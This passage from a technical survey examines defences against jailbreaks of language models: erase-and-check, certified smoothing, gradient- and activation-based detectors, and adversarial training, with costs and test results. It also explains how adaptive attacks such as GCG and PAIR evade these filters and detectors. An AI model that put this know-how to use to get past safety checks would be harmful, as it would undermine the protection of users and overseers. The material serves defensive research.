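An attacker can get around the simplest form with almost no extra effort by adding the same text somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe two broader forms. One tries deleting each block of up to *d* neighbouring tokens, and the other tries deleting each set of up to *d* tokens, wherever they are.

Take a prompt of *n* = 100 tokens, including those the attacker added, and let *d* = 20. Checking for a suffix takes *d* + 1 = 21 checks, including one on the whole prompt. For a single block, there are 100 places to delete one token, 99 to delete two, and so on down to 81 places to delete twenty. That makes 1,810 deletions and 1,811 checks. For scattered tokens, the number of checks is

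C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 20) ≈ 7 × 10^20.

The last column of the table assumes that each check takes one millisecond and that they run one after another.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 0.02 seconds |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 | 1.8 seconds |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10^20 | About 22 billion years |

Allowing for two separate blocks of added text would take more than a million checks. Weaker assumptions about where the attacker adds text require more computation, and the weakest, that added tokens can be scattered anywhere, is impractical for more than a few tokens. With the DistilBERT filter, Kumar and colleagues' check for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt when it allowed for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

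Harmless prompts require the full set of filter checks, because erase-and-check can accept a prompt only after checking every version. It can stop early when the filter flags a version.

### False positives and better filters

Each added check also raises the risk of rejecting a harmless prompt, since one mistaken flag is enough. If the filter wrongly flagged each version 2% of the time, independently, 21 checks would reject 35% of harmless prompts and 109 checks would reject 89%. Real errors are not independent, because the versions share most of their text, but the risk still grows.

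Hu and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem when they compared erase-and-check with their own defence, Gradient Cuff. They tested the single-block form with at most 109 versions per prompt and used the protected model itself as the filter. Erase-and-check rejected 86% of harmless prompts on Vicuna and 99% on Llama 2. With so many false rejections, a high detection rate is little evidence that the filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Llama 2, it rejected harmless prompts more than three times as often as it rejected harmful requests in Base64.

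A specialised filter can do much better. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on harmless prompts with parts deleted, so that it would learn not to flag such fragments. In the single-block form with up to 30 deleted tokens, it accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. It was up to 40 times as fast as Llama 2. These results may be somewhat optimistic because ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues used prompts from real users. The harmful requests for training and testing also came from the same collection.

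A faster filter or batching reduces the time per check but not the number of checks. If every check were 40 times as fast, checking for the single-block form would take about as long as checking for a suffix did originally, but checking for the scattered form would still be impractical.

Developers can reduce the number of checks only by giving up the certificate. Kumar and colleagues' randomised version checks a random 30% of the deletions. It detected more than 90% of GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens in less than 0.03 seconds, probably because removing most of a suffix often lets the filter recognise the request. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the remaining text look most harmful, and it detected more than 94% after nine rounds. Kumar and colleagues tuned the suffixes to fool the filter but not these search procedures, so an attacker who knew about the procedures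 might do better.

### Certificates based on hiding tokens

Random sampling can avoid the enormous number of copies needed when the changed tokens are scattered. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each copy and take a majority vote. The attack has no effect on a copy that hides every token the attacker changed. If enough copies hide them all, the attacker cannot change the result, wherever the changed tokens are. Ordinary models perform poorly on prompts with so many gaps, so the researchers first train the model on partly hidden prompts. They report that on Llama 3 (2024), the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts.

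This defence adds computation in training and on every query, and its guarantee still depends on how much text the attacker controls. Suppose the attacker controls 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens. In the worst case, every copy that shows any of those tokens produces the result the attacker wants, so the guarantee requires more than half of the copies to show none of them. Each copy can then show at most three tokens, which is far too few to judge what most prompts are asking for. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) similarly finds that certificates based on hiding tokens weaken exponentially as the attacker's suffix gets longer. It therefore replaces tokens with random ones, which gives stronger certificates.

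Most of these guarantees also apply only to a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and other earlier certified defences do not cover conversations, and attempts to extend certification to them. Running erase-and-check on a whole conversation of 1,000 tokens would take 19,811 checks to look for one added block of up to 20 tokens. It would also miss an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, because no deletion would leave a harmful request for the filter to find.

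## Detecting attacks from a model's gradients

Erase-and-check needs so many tests because it cannot locate the tokens an attacker added. Gradients can reduce this work, since one backward pass can estimate how much each token or weight affects a model's reply. GradSafe and Token Highlighter use gradients this way. Gradient Cuff instead estimates a gradient from up to 110 sampled answers, so it is much slower, but it catches a fairly wide range of attacks. More recent detectors read a model's activations in a single forward pass, without a backward pass or repeated answers.

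### What a gradient can reveal

A gradient shows how small changes to a model or its input would alter some quantity. GradSafe and Token Highlighter use the loss on a compliant reply, such as the word "Sure":

loss = −log P(reply | prompt).

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give that reply, from about 6.9 at a probability of 0.001 to about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss therefore shows which changes would make the model more likely to comply.

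Changing a safety-trained model's weights so that it complies with a harmful request means weakening its refusal training. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, conjectured that different harmful prompts would therefore produce similar gradients in some of the weights. A harmless prompt involves no refusal to weaken, so its gradients should look different.

Other changes are to the prompt. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient for an embedding shows how strongly that token affects the chance of a compliant reply. In a jailbreak, the most influential tokens may be those that get round the refusal training. Attackers can use the same information to search for jailbreaks, and developers can use it to generate attacks for adversarial training.

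### GradSafe

GradSafe starts from four reference prompts, two harmful and two harmless. Xie and colleagues paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight in the 2023 model Llama 2-7B. They split these gradients into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of a weight matrix, and averaged the two harmful prompts' gradients to get a reference for each slice.

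They then measured how closely each prompt's gradients matched the reference, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues called a slice safety-critical if its average similarity to the reference was at least 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones. About 200,000 slices, or 8%, met this threshold. To check a new prompt, GradSafe computes the prompt's gradients in the same way and averages their similarity to the reference over the safety-critical slices. In the main tests, it flagged any prompt that scored above 0.25.

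The XSTest test set contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts but flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it caught 67% of the toxic prompts, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. On both sets it did better overall than Llama Guard, which was trained on about 10,000 examples.

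However, many of these unsafe prompts were plain requests, not attempts to get round a refusal. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so their results are weak evidence of how well GradSafe handles different attack types. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Llama 3-8B, a 2024 model. GradSafe stopped 96% of AutoDAN prompts, but only 23% of GCG prompts and 8% of harmful requests in Bengali. It reduced the average success rate across nine attacks only from 23.7% to 22.4%.

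GradSafe also depends heavily on the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 2 without that training, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a detector ranks unsafe prompts above harmless ones. On XSTest, the score fell from 0.936 with safety training to 0.574 without it, while random guessing would score about 0.44.

Weak safety training may also explain some of the results in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which retested GradSafe in 2026 on ten attacks and four older models. GradSafe's average AUROC was 0.81 on Llama 2 but 0.38 on Vicuna, which refuses far fewer harmful requests. The Vicuna result is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5, because attacks usually scored lower than harmless prompts.

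Each check takes one forward pass and one backward pass over the prompt and the word "Sure". A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and both grow with the number of tokens. So for a 100-token prompt, the check takes about as much arithmetic as writing a 300-token answer. The check is much faster, though, because the model does not write anything.

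Memory is the bigger problem. At two bytes per number, gradients for 7 billion weights take 14 gigabytes, about as much as the model itself. Keeping only the safety-critical slices makes the stored reference much smaller, but the backward pass still needs working memory. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GradSafe added much less delay than Gradient Cuff, but it added more memory use than several guardrails that load a second language model.

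### Token Highlighter

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, used gradients to weaken an attack instead of blocking the prompt. As *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes it, the defence works in four steps:

1. Compute the loss on an affirmative opening to the answer.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss for each token's embedding, and take its length as a measure of the token's influence.
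3. Select a fixed percentage of the tokens, starting with the most influential.
4. Shrink the embeddings of those tokens and let the model answer the altered prompt.

Shrinking a token reduces its influence without deleting it, so a harmless prompt may still make sense to the model. In tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, Token Highlighter reduced the success of several attacks, and the models still answered ordinary instructions competently. But Hu and colleagues found that shrinking a larger share of the tokens lowered both the attack success rate and the quality of answers.

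The defence needs one forward pass and one backward pass before the model answers. It should need less computation and memory than GradSafe because it needs gradients only for the token embeddings. For a 100-token prompt on Llama 2-7B, which uses 4,096 numbers per embedding, that means about 410,000 gradient values instead of 7 billion. Without gradients for the weights, the backward pass also takes only about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The system still has to keep the forward pass's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass has used them.

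Token Highlighter assumes that jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with an affirmative phrase, and that a limited share of the prompt's tokens is responsible. The second assumption fits a gibberish suffix well but may not fit a long, readable story, because the story's effect could be spread over most of the text.

### How Gradient Cuff works

Gradient Cuff looks at how often the model refuses a prompt, and how easily that changes. Models usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt *x* as

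φ(*x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model refuses. The refusal loss is therefore the probability that the model gives an answer that is not a refusal. Since nobody can observe this probability directly, Gradient Cuff estimates it from N sampled answers:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ *Y*ᵢ,

where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* contains a stock refusal phrase and 0 if it does not. If the model refuses 3 out of 10 times, *f*(*x*) is 0.7.

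Hu and colleagues found that harmful prompts tend to have a lower refusal loss than harmless ones, and that their loss changes more sharply when the prompt's embeddings change slightly. A backward pass cannot measure this steepness, because sampling an answer and searching it for phrases are not smooth calculations. Gradient Cuff therefore needs no backward pass, despite its name. It picks P random directions, moves every token's embedding a small distance μ in each direction, and samples another N answers each time. The estimated gradient is

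*g*(*x*) = Σ [ *f*(*x* moved by μ*u*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*) ] / μ × *u*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the *i*th random direction and the sum runs over all P of them.

For example, suppose a model complies with a jailbreak in 8 out of 10 samples, but in only 3 out of 10 after a small change to the embeddings. With μ = 0.02, the value used in the main tests, the slope in that direction is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.02 = −25. If the model complies with a harmless prompt every time, before and after the change, the slope is 0.

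Some of the measured steepness may be due to chance. If a model complies with a prompt 80% of the time regardless of changes to the embeddings, two sets of ten answers will still typically differ by one or two refusals. The estimated gradient can therefore be large simply because the model answers inconsistently. This probably helps Gradient Cuff detect attacks, since models rarely refuse harmless prompts at random.

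The defence then applies a two-stage test:

1. Reject the prompt if *f*(*x*) is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half of the time.
2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient and reject the prompt if its length, ‖*g*(*x*)‖, is above a threshold.

The developers need no jailbreaks to set this threshold, because they base it on an acceptable false positive rate for the two stages together, such as 5%.

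The gradient stage raised refusals of jailbreak prompts in tests on two models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. Vicuna refused 23% of jailbreak prompts across six attacks with no defence, 30% with the system but without its gradient stage, and 74% with the gradient stage included, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.4%. On Llama 2, the gradient stage raised refusals of jailbreaks from 70% to 88%.

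Unlike the perplexity filter, Gradient Cuff also caught many readable attacks. Vicuna refused 49% of AutoDAN prompts and 57% of TAP prompts with Gradient Cuff, compared with 1% and 18% with the perplexity filter. Gradient Cuff also preserved more of the model's usefulness than SmoothLLM did, because it does not alter the prompts it accepts. On MMLU, Llama 2 scored 38% with Gradient Cuff and 27% with SmoothLLM.

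### Who pays for the 110 calls

Stage one takes N calls to the model. Stage two takes another N calls for each of the P directions, so the total is

q = N + N × P = N(P + 1).

With N = P = 10, this takes 10 × 11 = 110 calls. Returning an answer takes one more call, unless the system reuses an answer from stage one.

A prompt rejected at stage one takes 10 calls, while a harmless prompt normally goes through both stages, which takes 110. If stage one rejects a share *r* of prompts, the average number of calls is 10 + 100 × (1 − *r*). On Llama 2, stage one rejected at most about 1% of harmless prompts and 70% of jailbreaks, so the average was about 109 calls for a harmless prompt but could be as low as 40 for a jailbreak. Because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, harmless prompts would account for almost all of the overhead.

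The number of calls is adjustable. Hu and colleagues increased it from 10 to 40 in two ways. Adding directions raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks by 13.7 percentage points, while sampling more answers for each direction raised it by only 2.6. Gradient Cuff needed more than about 20 calls before it clearly outperformed SmoothLLM with the same number of calls.

Because the calls run in batches, all 110 took only 11.2 times as long as a single undefended answer on Llama 2, and the 10 calls of stage one took 2.3 times as long. On Vicuna, the full defence took 4.59 seconds, about as long as SmoothLLM with 110 copies, while the undefended model took 0.41 seconds.

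Batching also uses more memory, because the processor holds the intermediate results for every copy at once. Peak memory on Vicuna rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Vicuna-7B stores about half a megabyte per token when generating text, so 110 copies of 300 tokens each would need about 17 gigabytes, close to the measured increase of 16.

Wang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff used almost no extra memory but had one of the longest delays of any guardrail they tested. They probably ran the calls one at a time or in small batches, which would save memory but take longer. Their results for SmoothLLM are consistent with this, since it also needed no extra memory in their benchmark, although Hu and colleagues had measured an increase of 17 gigabytes. This explanation is an inference from the measurements, and differences in models or software may have contributed.

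### What Gradient Cuff assumes

Gradient Cuff needs white-box access, because it has to change the prompt's embeddings.

The defence also relies on a model that already refuses sometimes. If an attack makes every sampled answer comply, even after the defence changes the embeddings, then *f*(*x*) is always 1, the estimated gradient is 0, and the prompt passes both stages. The same could happen if the model refuses harmful requests without using any of the stock phrases, because the defence would count those refusals as compliance.

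Gradient Cuff still depends on the assumption that attacks produce a steep loss surface. This is broader than assuming that they contain gibberish or a fragile suffix, so the method is useful against several attack types.

Later tests only partly support the claim that Gradient Cuff works against many types of attack. On Llama 3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 23.7% to 14.8%. It lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that adjusts to the target, from 91% to 64%. This was the lowest rate for any guardrail they tested, but most of the attacks still succeeded. Gradient Cuff also blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail in the benchmark.

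The 2026 retest in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* produced much worse results, with average AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67 on four models. For GCG on Llama 2, the paper gives an AUROC of 0.57, but it also reports that Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.85. The two tests used different harmless prompts, and a single score may represent a two-stage test poorly. The low AUROCs are therefore weak evidence that the defence fails.

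### When attackers adapt to Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to their own defence, Gradient Cuff. The adaptive versions of PAIR and TAP needed only the system's replies, while the adaptive version of GCG used full access to the model and the details of the defence. The table shows the share of prompts that the defended system refused.

| Attack | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, adaptive | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, adaptive |
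|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 78% | 69% | 36% |
| TAP | 95% | 90% | 57% | 56% |
| GCG | 99% | 99% | 89% | 88% |

The result for PAIR on Vicuna is serious because the share of prompts that got past the system rose from 31% to 64%, and the attacker did not need to see inside the model. More access does not always make an attack stronger, since the adaptive GCG prompts did hardly any better than the originals.

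The adaptive version of GCG flattened the loss surface somewhat. On Vicuna, the median length of the estimated gradient fell from 876 to 636, but the threshold was 131, and the 25th percentile was still 375. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a much harder search problem. A better search might still succeed, since PAIR had already found many prompts that passed.

### Reading activations in one forward pass

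A model produces activations at every layer as it processes a prompt, before it answers. A detector that reads these activations needs no backward pass or sampled answers, so it avoids the main computational overhead of both GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. It still needs access to the model's internals, and it still depends on attacks producing recognisable patterns there.

The classifiers in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* learn to recognise this trace from a sample of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They add little computation because they are small and work on a compressed form of each layer's activations. Skipping the layers with the strongest signs of an attack may reduce the computation needed for an answer.

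The same study found similar patterns in models without safety training. This suggests that activations can separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts even when the model hasn't been trained to refuse, so a detector that uses them would not need one of GradSafe's assumptions. But the classifiers may partly be detecting the style of the jailbreaks in their sample.

Other activation detectors use particular layers. HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer. SaP draws a boundary around safe activations in one layer. HiddenDetect measures how closely activations in selected layers match a direction associated with refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested these three detectors, GradSafe, and the paper's own detector, MTK, against versions of GCG adapted to each one. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector.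 The table shows the share of attacks detected, with thresholds set to block about 5% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | What it reads | Original GCG, Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG, Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | Last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| SaP | One layer | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | Selected layers | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| MTK | All layers | 95% | 76% | 85% |

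Reading activations takes less computation than computing gradients, but it is not necessarily more robust. An attacker who knows which layers matter for detection can make a prompt look harmless in those layers and still get a harmful answer. On Vicuna, between 81% and 92% of the adaptive attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection by GradSafe, HSF, SaP or HiddenDetect.

MTK is designed to make this harder by following a prompt through every layer. It uses stored activations from 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks these 1,600 prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average should be low in every layer for a harmless prompt, but higher for a jailbreak in some layers, where the model represents it more like a harmful request. An anomaly detector trained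 only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of these averages.

This adds little computation. On a model with 32 layers, MTK compares the prompt with 51,200 stored activations. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so the comparison takes about 210 million multiplications, or about 3% of what a model with 7 billion weights performs for one token. Storing the activations at two bytes per number takes about 0.4 gigabytes. The paper also reports that using only the later half of the layers roughly halves the detector's computation and still gives good results.

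MTK needs no sample of jailbreaks, and its average AUROC across ten attacks was between 0.92 and 0.95 on four models from 2023 and 2024. These scores may be somewhat inflated because about a third of the harmful reference prompts came from AdvBench, the collection of requests the researchers also used to make the test jailbreaks. When they varied the sources of the reference prompts, the average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.88.

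The adaptive test gave encouraging results, but every attack in it was a version of GCG. Because ranks change in jumps, an attacker cannot compute gradients through MTK, so the researchers optimised three substitute measures for 1,000 rounds each. In every setting tested on Llama 2, at most 19% of attacks both worked and escaped detection. An adaptive version of PAIR would be a more informative test of MTK, because PAIR needs no gradients and was the most effective attack against Gradient Cuff.

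## Training a model on attacks

Developers can also use gradients to create attacks during training and teach the model to refuse them. This adversarial training adds little or no computation to later queries. However, developers must decide in advance which attacks to search for, and the search can take far more computation than the rest of the training.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the attack that works best against the current model, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that this attack works less well. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which dealt with image classifiers, treated the two steps as a single problem:

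min over *θ* of E[ max over *a* in T(*x*) of L(*θ*, *a*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the language model's weights, *x* is a harmful request, and T(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may use. L is a loss that is high when the model gives a harmful answer, and E is the average over the requests in the training data.

Suppose T(*x*) contains three versions of a request, and the model complies with them 1%, 5% and 60% of the time. The inner step selects the third version, and the outer step trains the model to refuse it. If the model then complies with that version only 2% of the time, the next round uses the second version, which now has the highest compliance rate. Even once the highest rate in the set falls to 1%, a version outside the set might still succeed more often.

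T(*x*) therefore represents the assumed attack type mathematically, and in the 2017 paper, defining it is the first step towards any guarantee. The inner search is the main overhead because developers have to repeat it as the weights change.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, explain how the problem changes for language models. The inner step looks for the version that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The outer step then reduces

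L = log P(harmful answer | *a*) − log P(refusal | *a*),

which makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A model could achieve this by refusing everything, so developers usually train it on ordinary conversations at the same time.

### Why the inner search is expensive

Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations are enough to find an attack on an image classifier. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts in the direction the gradient indicates, but a token can only be replaced with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements, then runs the model to find which works best.

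A standard GCG search has 500 steps, with 512 candidates at each step, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. That makes

500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations

for one 20-token suffix. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, put the time at 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights. A training run with 50,000 examples would need about 16,700 processor-hours to find a new suffix for each one, or nearly two years on a single A100.

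Finding the suffixes once and reusing them would take less computation, but every update changes the model, so an old suffix may no longer be close to the worst attack in the set. Jain and colleagues tried simpler forms of adversarial training in 2023 and concluded that making it work for language models was still an open problem.

Training on shorter suffixes might make the search easier. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work in which training on suffixes of one length protected against suffixes quadratically longer. This would extend the protection to more suffixes without extra computation, but not to other types of attack.

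### How R2D2 reduced the cost

*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2, which reduces the cost by continuing old searches instead of starting new ones:

1. Keep a pool of 180 GCG attacks.
2. Before each update, pick eight of them and run five more GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. Train the model to refuse these eight attacks, and to answer ordinary conversations normally.
4. Every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

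Each update therefore takes 40 GCG steps, while eight full searches would take 4,000. Over the 500 updates that *HarmBench* describes, each slot in the pool gets an average of about 110 steps. The training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 2023 version of Mistral 7B trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack tested, but the gains were smaller against PAIR and TAP, which work differently from GCG. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

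R2D2 also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model had partly learned the writing style of the training requests. It refused harmless requests in that style and complied with some harmful ones in another. *MixAT* (2025) reports that the R2D2 model answered only 34% of 250 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, while a similar model without adversarial training answered 99%.

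### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through tokens by attacking the model's token embeddings. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker may move each token's embedding by up to a small distance ε. The inner step starts with a small change δ and repeats

δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ log P(harmful answer | *x* + δ))

ten times, where α is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Since embeddings can change gradually, the search can follow the gradient directly and has no candidates to test.

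Each round takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so one attack takes 20 passes. R2D2 needs 2,570 for its five GCG steps, 128.5 times as many. Over the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations. Their headline figure of 299 times less computation compares CAPO with R2D2.

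The practical saving is smaller, partly because the total for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates, four times the number given in *HarmBench*. Passes also take different amounts of time, because a processor can evaluate many GCG candidates together and most of them need no backward pass. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-weight model takes 128 processor-hours and $192 with R2D2, but about 13 processor-hours and $20 with CAT, roughly a tenth as much.

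Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes to the model's hidden activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers spread through the network. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so changes there might stand in for many different text attacks. Combined with embedding attacks, LAT used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours.

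On Llama 3-8B, a 2024 model, this combination reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Ordinary refusal training, which used a ninth as many passes, cut GCG's success rate to 3.9%, but PAIR still succeeded 14.3% of the time. Most of the protection against GCG therefore did not require the inner search, but the protection against PAIR apparently did.

### The assumption behind the cheaper methods

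R2D2 relies on attacks resembling GCG suffixes. CAT and LAT rely on the assumption that a model which resists small changes to its embeddings or activations will also resist changes to the text. But most perturbed embeddings match no real token, so nobody could type them, and a reworded request can move the embeddings much further than the training limit ε.

Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether the protection carries over. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, CAT made all five models more resistant on average to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. When they trained one model with CAPO but without the attack perturbations, its robustness did not improve, so the protection came from the perturbations.

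They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported *p*-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why training on embedding attacks can help a model resist text attacks. However, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that both R2D2 and CAT can overfit to the attacks used in training.

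### Optimising a protective prompt

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) applies the same min-max idea without changing the weights. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searched for a 20-token string that the system adds after every user's prompt to make refusals of harmful requests more likely. The search works much like GCG with the opposite goal:

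1. Add the current protective string to each of 25 harmful requests.
2. Every 50 steps, apply known attacks to these requests and keep the most damaging one. The known attacks are GCG, PAIR and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks.
3. Use gradients to propose 64 replacements for tokens in the protective string.
4. Keep the replacement that makes refusals most likely across all the requests, and repeat for 500 steps.

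Zhou and colleagues ran this search on Llama 2 and used the resulting string on other models, including some whose weights they could not access. Adversarial training must be repeated for each model, so a string that works on several models could save a lot of computation.

The search tests 500 × 64 = 32,000 strings against 25 requests each, which takes 800,000 evaluations, in addition to the computation needed to create the attacks. Zhou and colleagues report that the whole search takes a few hours. Afterwards, each query needs only 20 extra tokens. For a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, that increases the amount of text by 5%, whereas SmoothLLM with ten copies runs the model ten times.

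Even so, the small overhead on each query eventually adds up to more than the one-off computation. If each evaluation in the search covers about 150 tokens, the 800,000 evaluations process 120 million tokens. At 20 extra tokens per query, a service would add that many tokens after 6 million queries, or somewhat later if the computation used to create the attacks is included.

On the benchmark that supplied its attacks, RPO reduced PAIR's success rate against GPT-4, a model from 2023, from 50% to 6%. On *HarmBench*, PAIR's success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, even though PAIR was one of the attacks used to optimise the string. Matching the attack type was evidently not enough, and differences between the benchmarks' harmful requests or judges probably mattered too.

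The gains against held-out attacks were also modest. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 37.6% to 35.8%, and AutoDAN's on Vicuna-13B fell from 65.9% to 59.5%. This is to be expected from Zhou and colleagues' theoretical analysis, in which protection carries over to attackers weaker than those used in the search but may degrade against stronger ones. When *MixAT* tested the published RPO string on Llama 3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for every request, compared with 90% of requests without it. Nasr and colleagues later defeated RPO more than 95% of the time with adaptive attacks.

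### Attacks prepared in advance

Research on image classifiers had already shown that the robustness gained from training on attacks depends on when developers create them. Nasr and colleagues summarise that training on precomputed or weak attacks generalises poorly and soon fails against an adaptive attacker. Training gives meaningful robustness only when developers optimise the attacks during training, and then only against the range of attacks searched.

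A likely reason is that once the model has learned to refuse a stored attack, training on it again changes little, even if a slightly different attack would still work. Searching for new attacks during training can find such variants, so the model has to become robust to a wider range of attacks.

*MixAT* tests this directly for language models. It perturbs the embeddings of readable jailbreaks, combining text attacks with gradient search, which takes less compute. When the researchers created all the attacks on the original model before training, the share of requests broken by at least one attack roughly doubled. On Zephyr-7B it rose from 12.5% to 25%, and on Llama 3-8B, where it had been 25%, it reached 52.5%. These tests used only 40 requests, but the effect was similar on both models.

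Searching for attacks during training doesn't solve the problem of attacks outside the set used for training. For image models, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains effective in tests, but scales poorly to larger models, does not transfer to other threat models, and reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

Adding attack types widens the range of attacks a model is trained to resist, but makes training slower and more expensive. The standard version of MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes to train on Llama 3-8B, at an estimated cost of $8.30. When GCG attacks made up 10% of the training examples, training took 12 hours 50 minutes and cost an estimated $64.20, even though each GCG search ran for only 100 steps. GCG's success rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, and the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 25% to 15%.

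### Results on held-out attacks

The 2025 results for MixAT suggested that its protection generalised well. MixAT used only one kind of readable jailbreak in training, but on Llama 3-8B it reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP, two attacks held out of training, to 2.5% each. With CAT, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, about the same as with no defence.

Small differences between tests can change such comparisons. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, on a model of the same type. *MixAT* reported almost the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both studies used 40 requests from *HarmBench*. The formatting around each prompt may be one cause, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that it had a large effect on how often R2D2 refused.

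A newer attack exposed a much larger gap. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) produced varied, natural prompts with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given answer. They tested this attack and four others on 100 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3-8B. Best-of-N makes many random attempts. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks worked.

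| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
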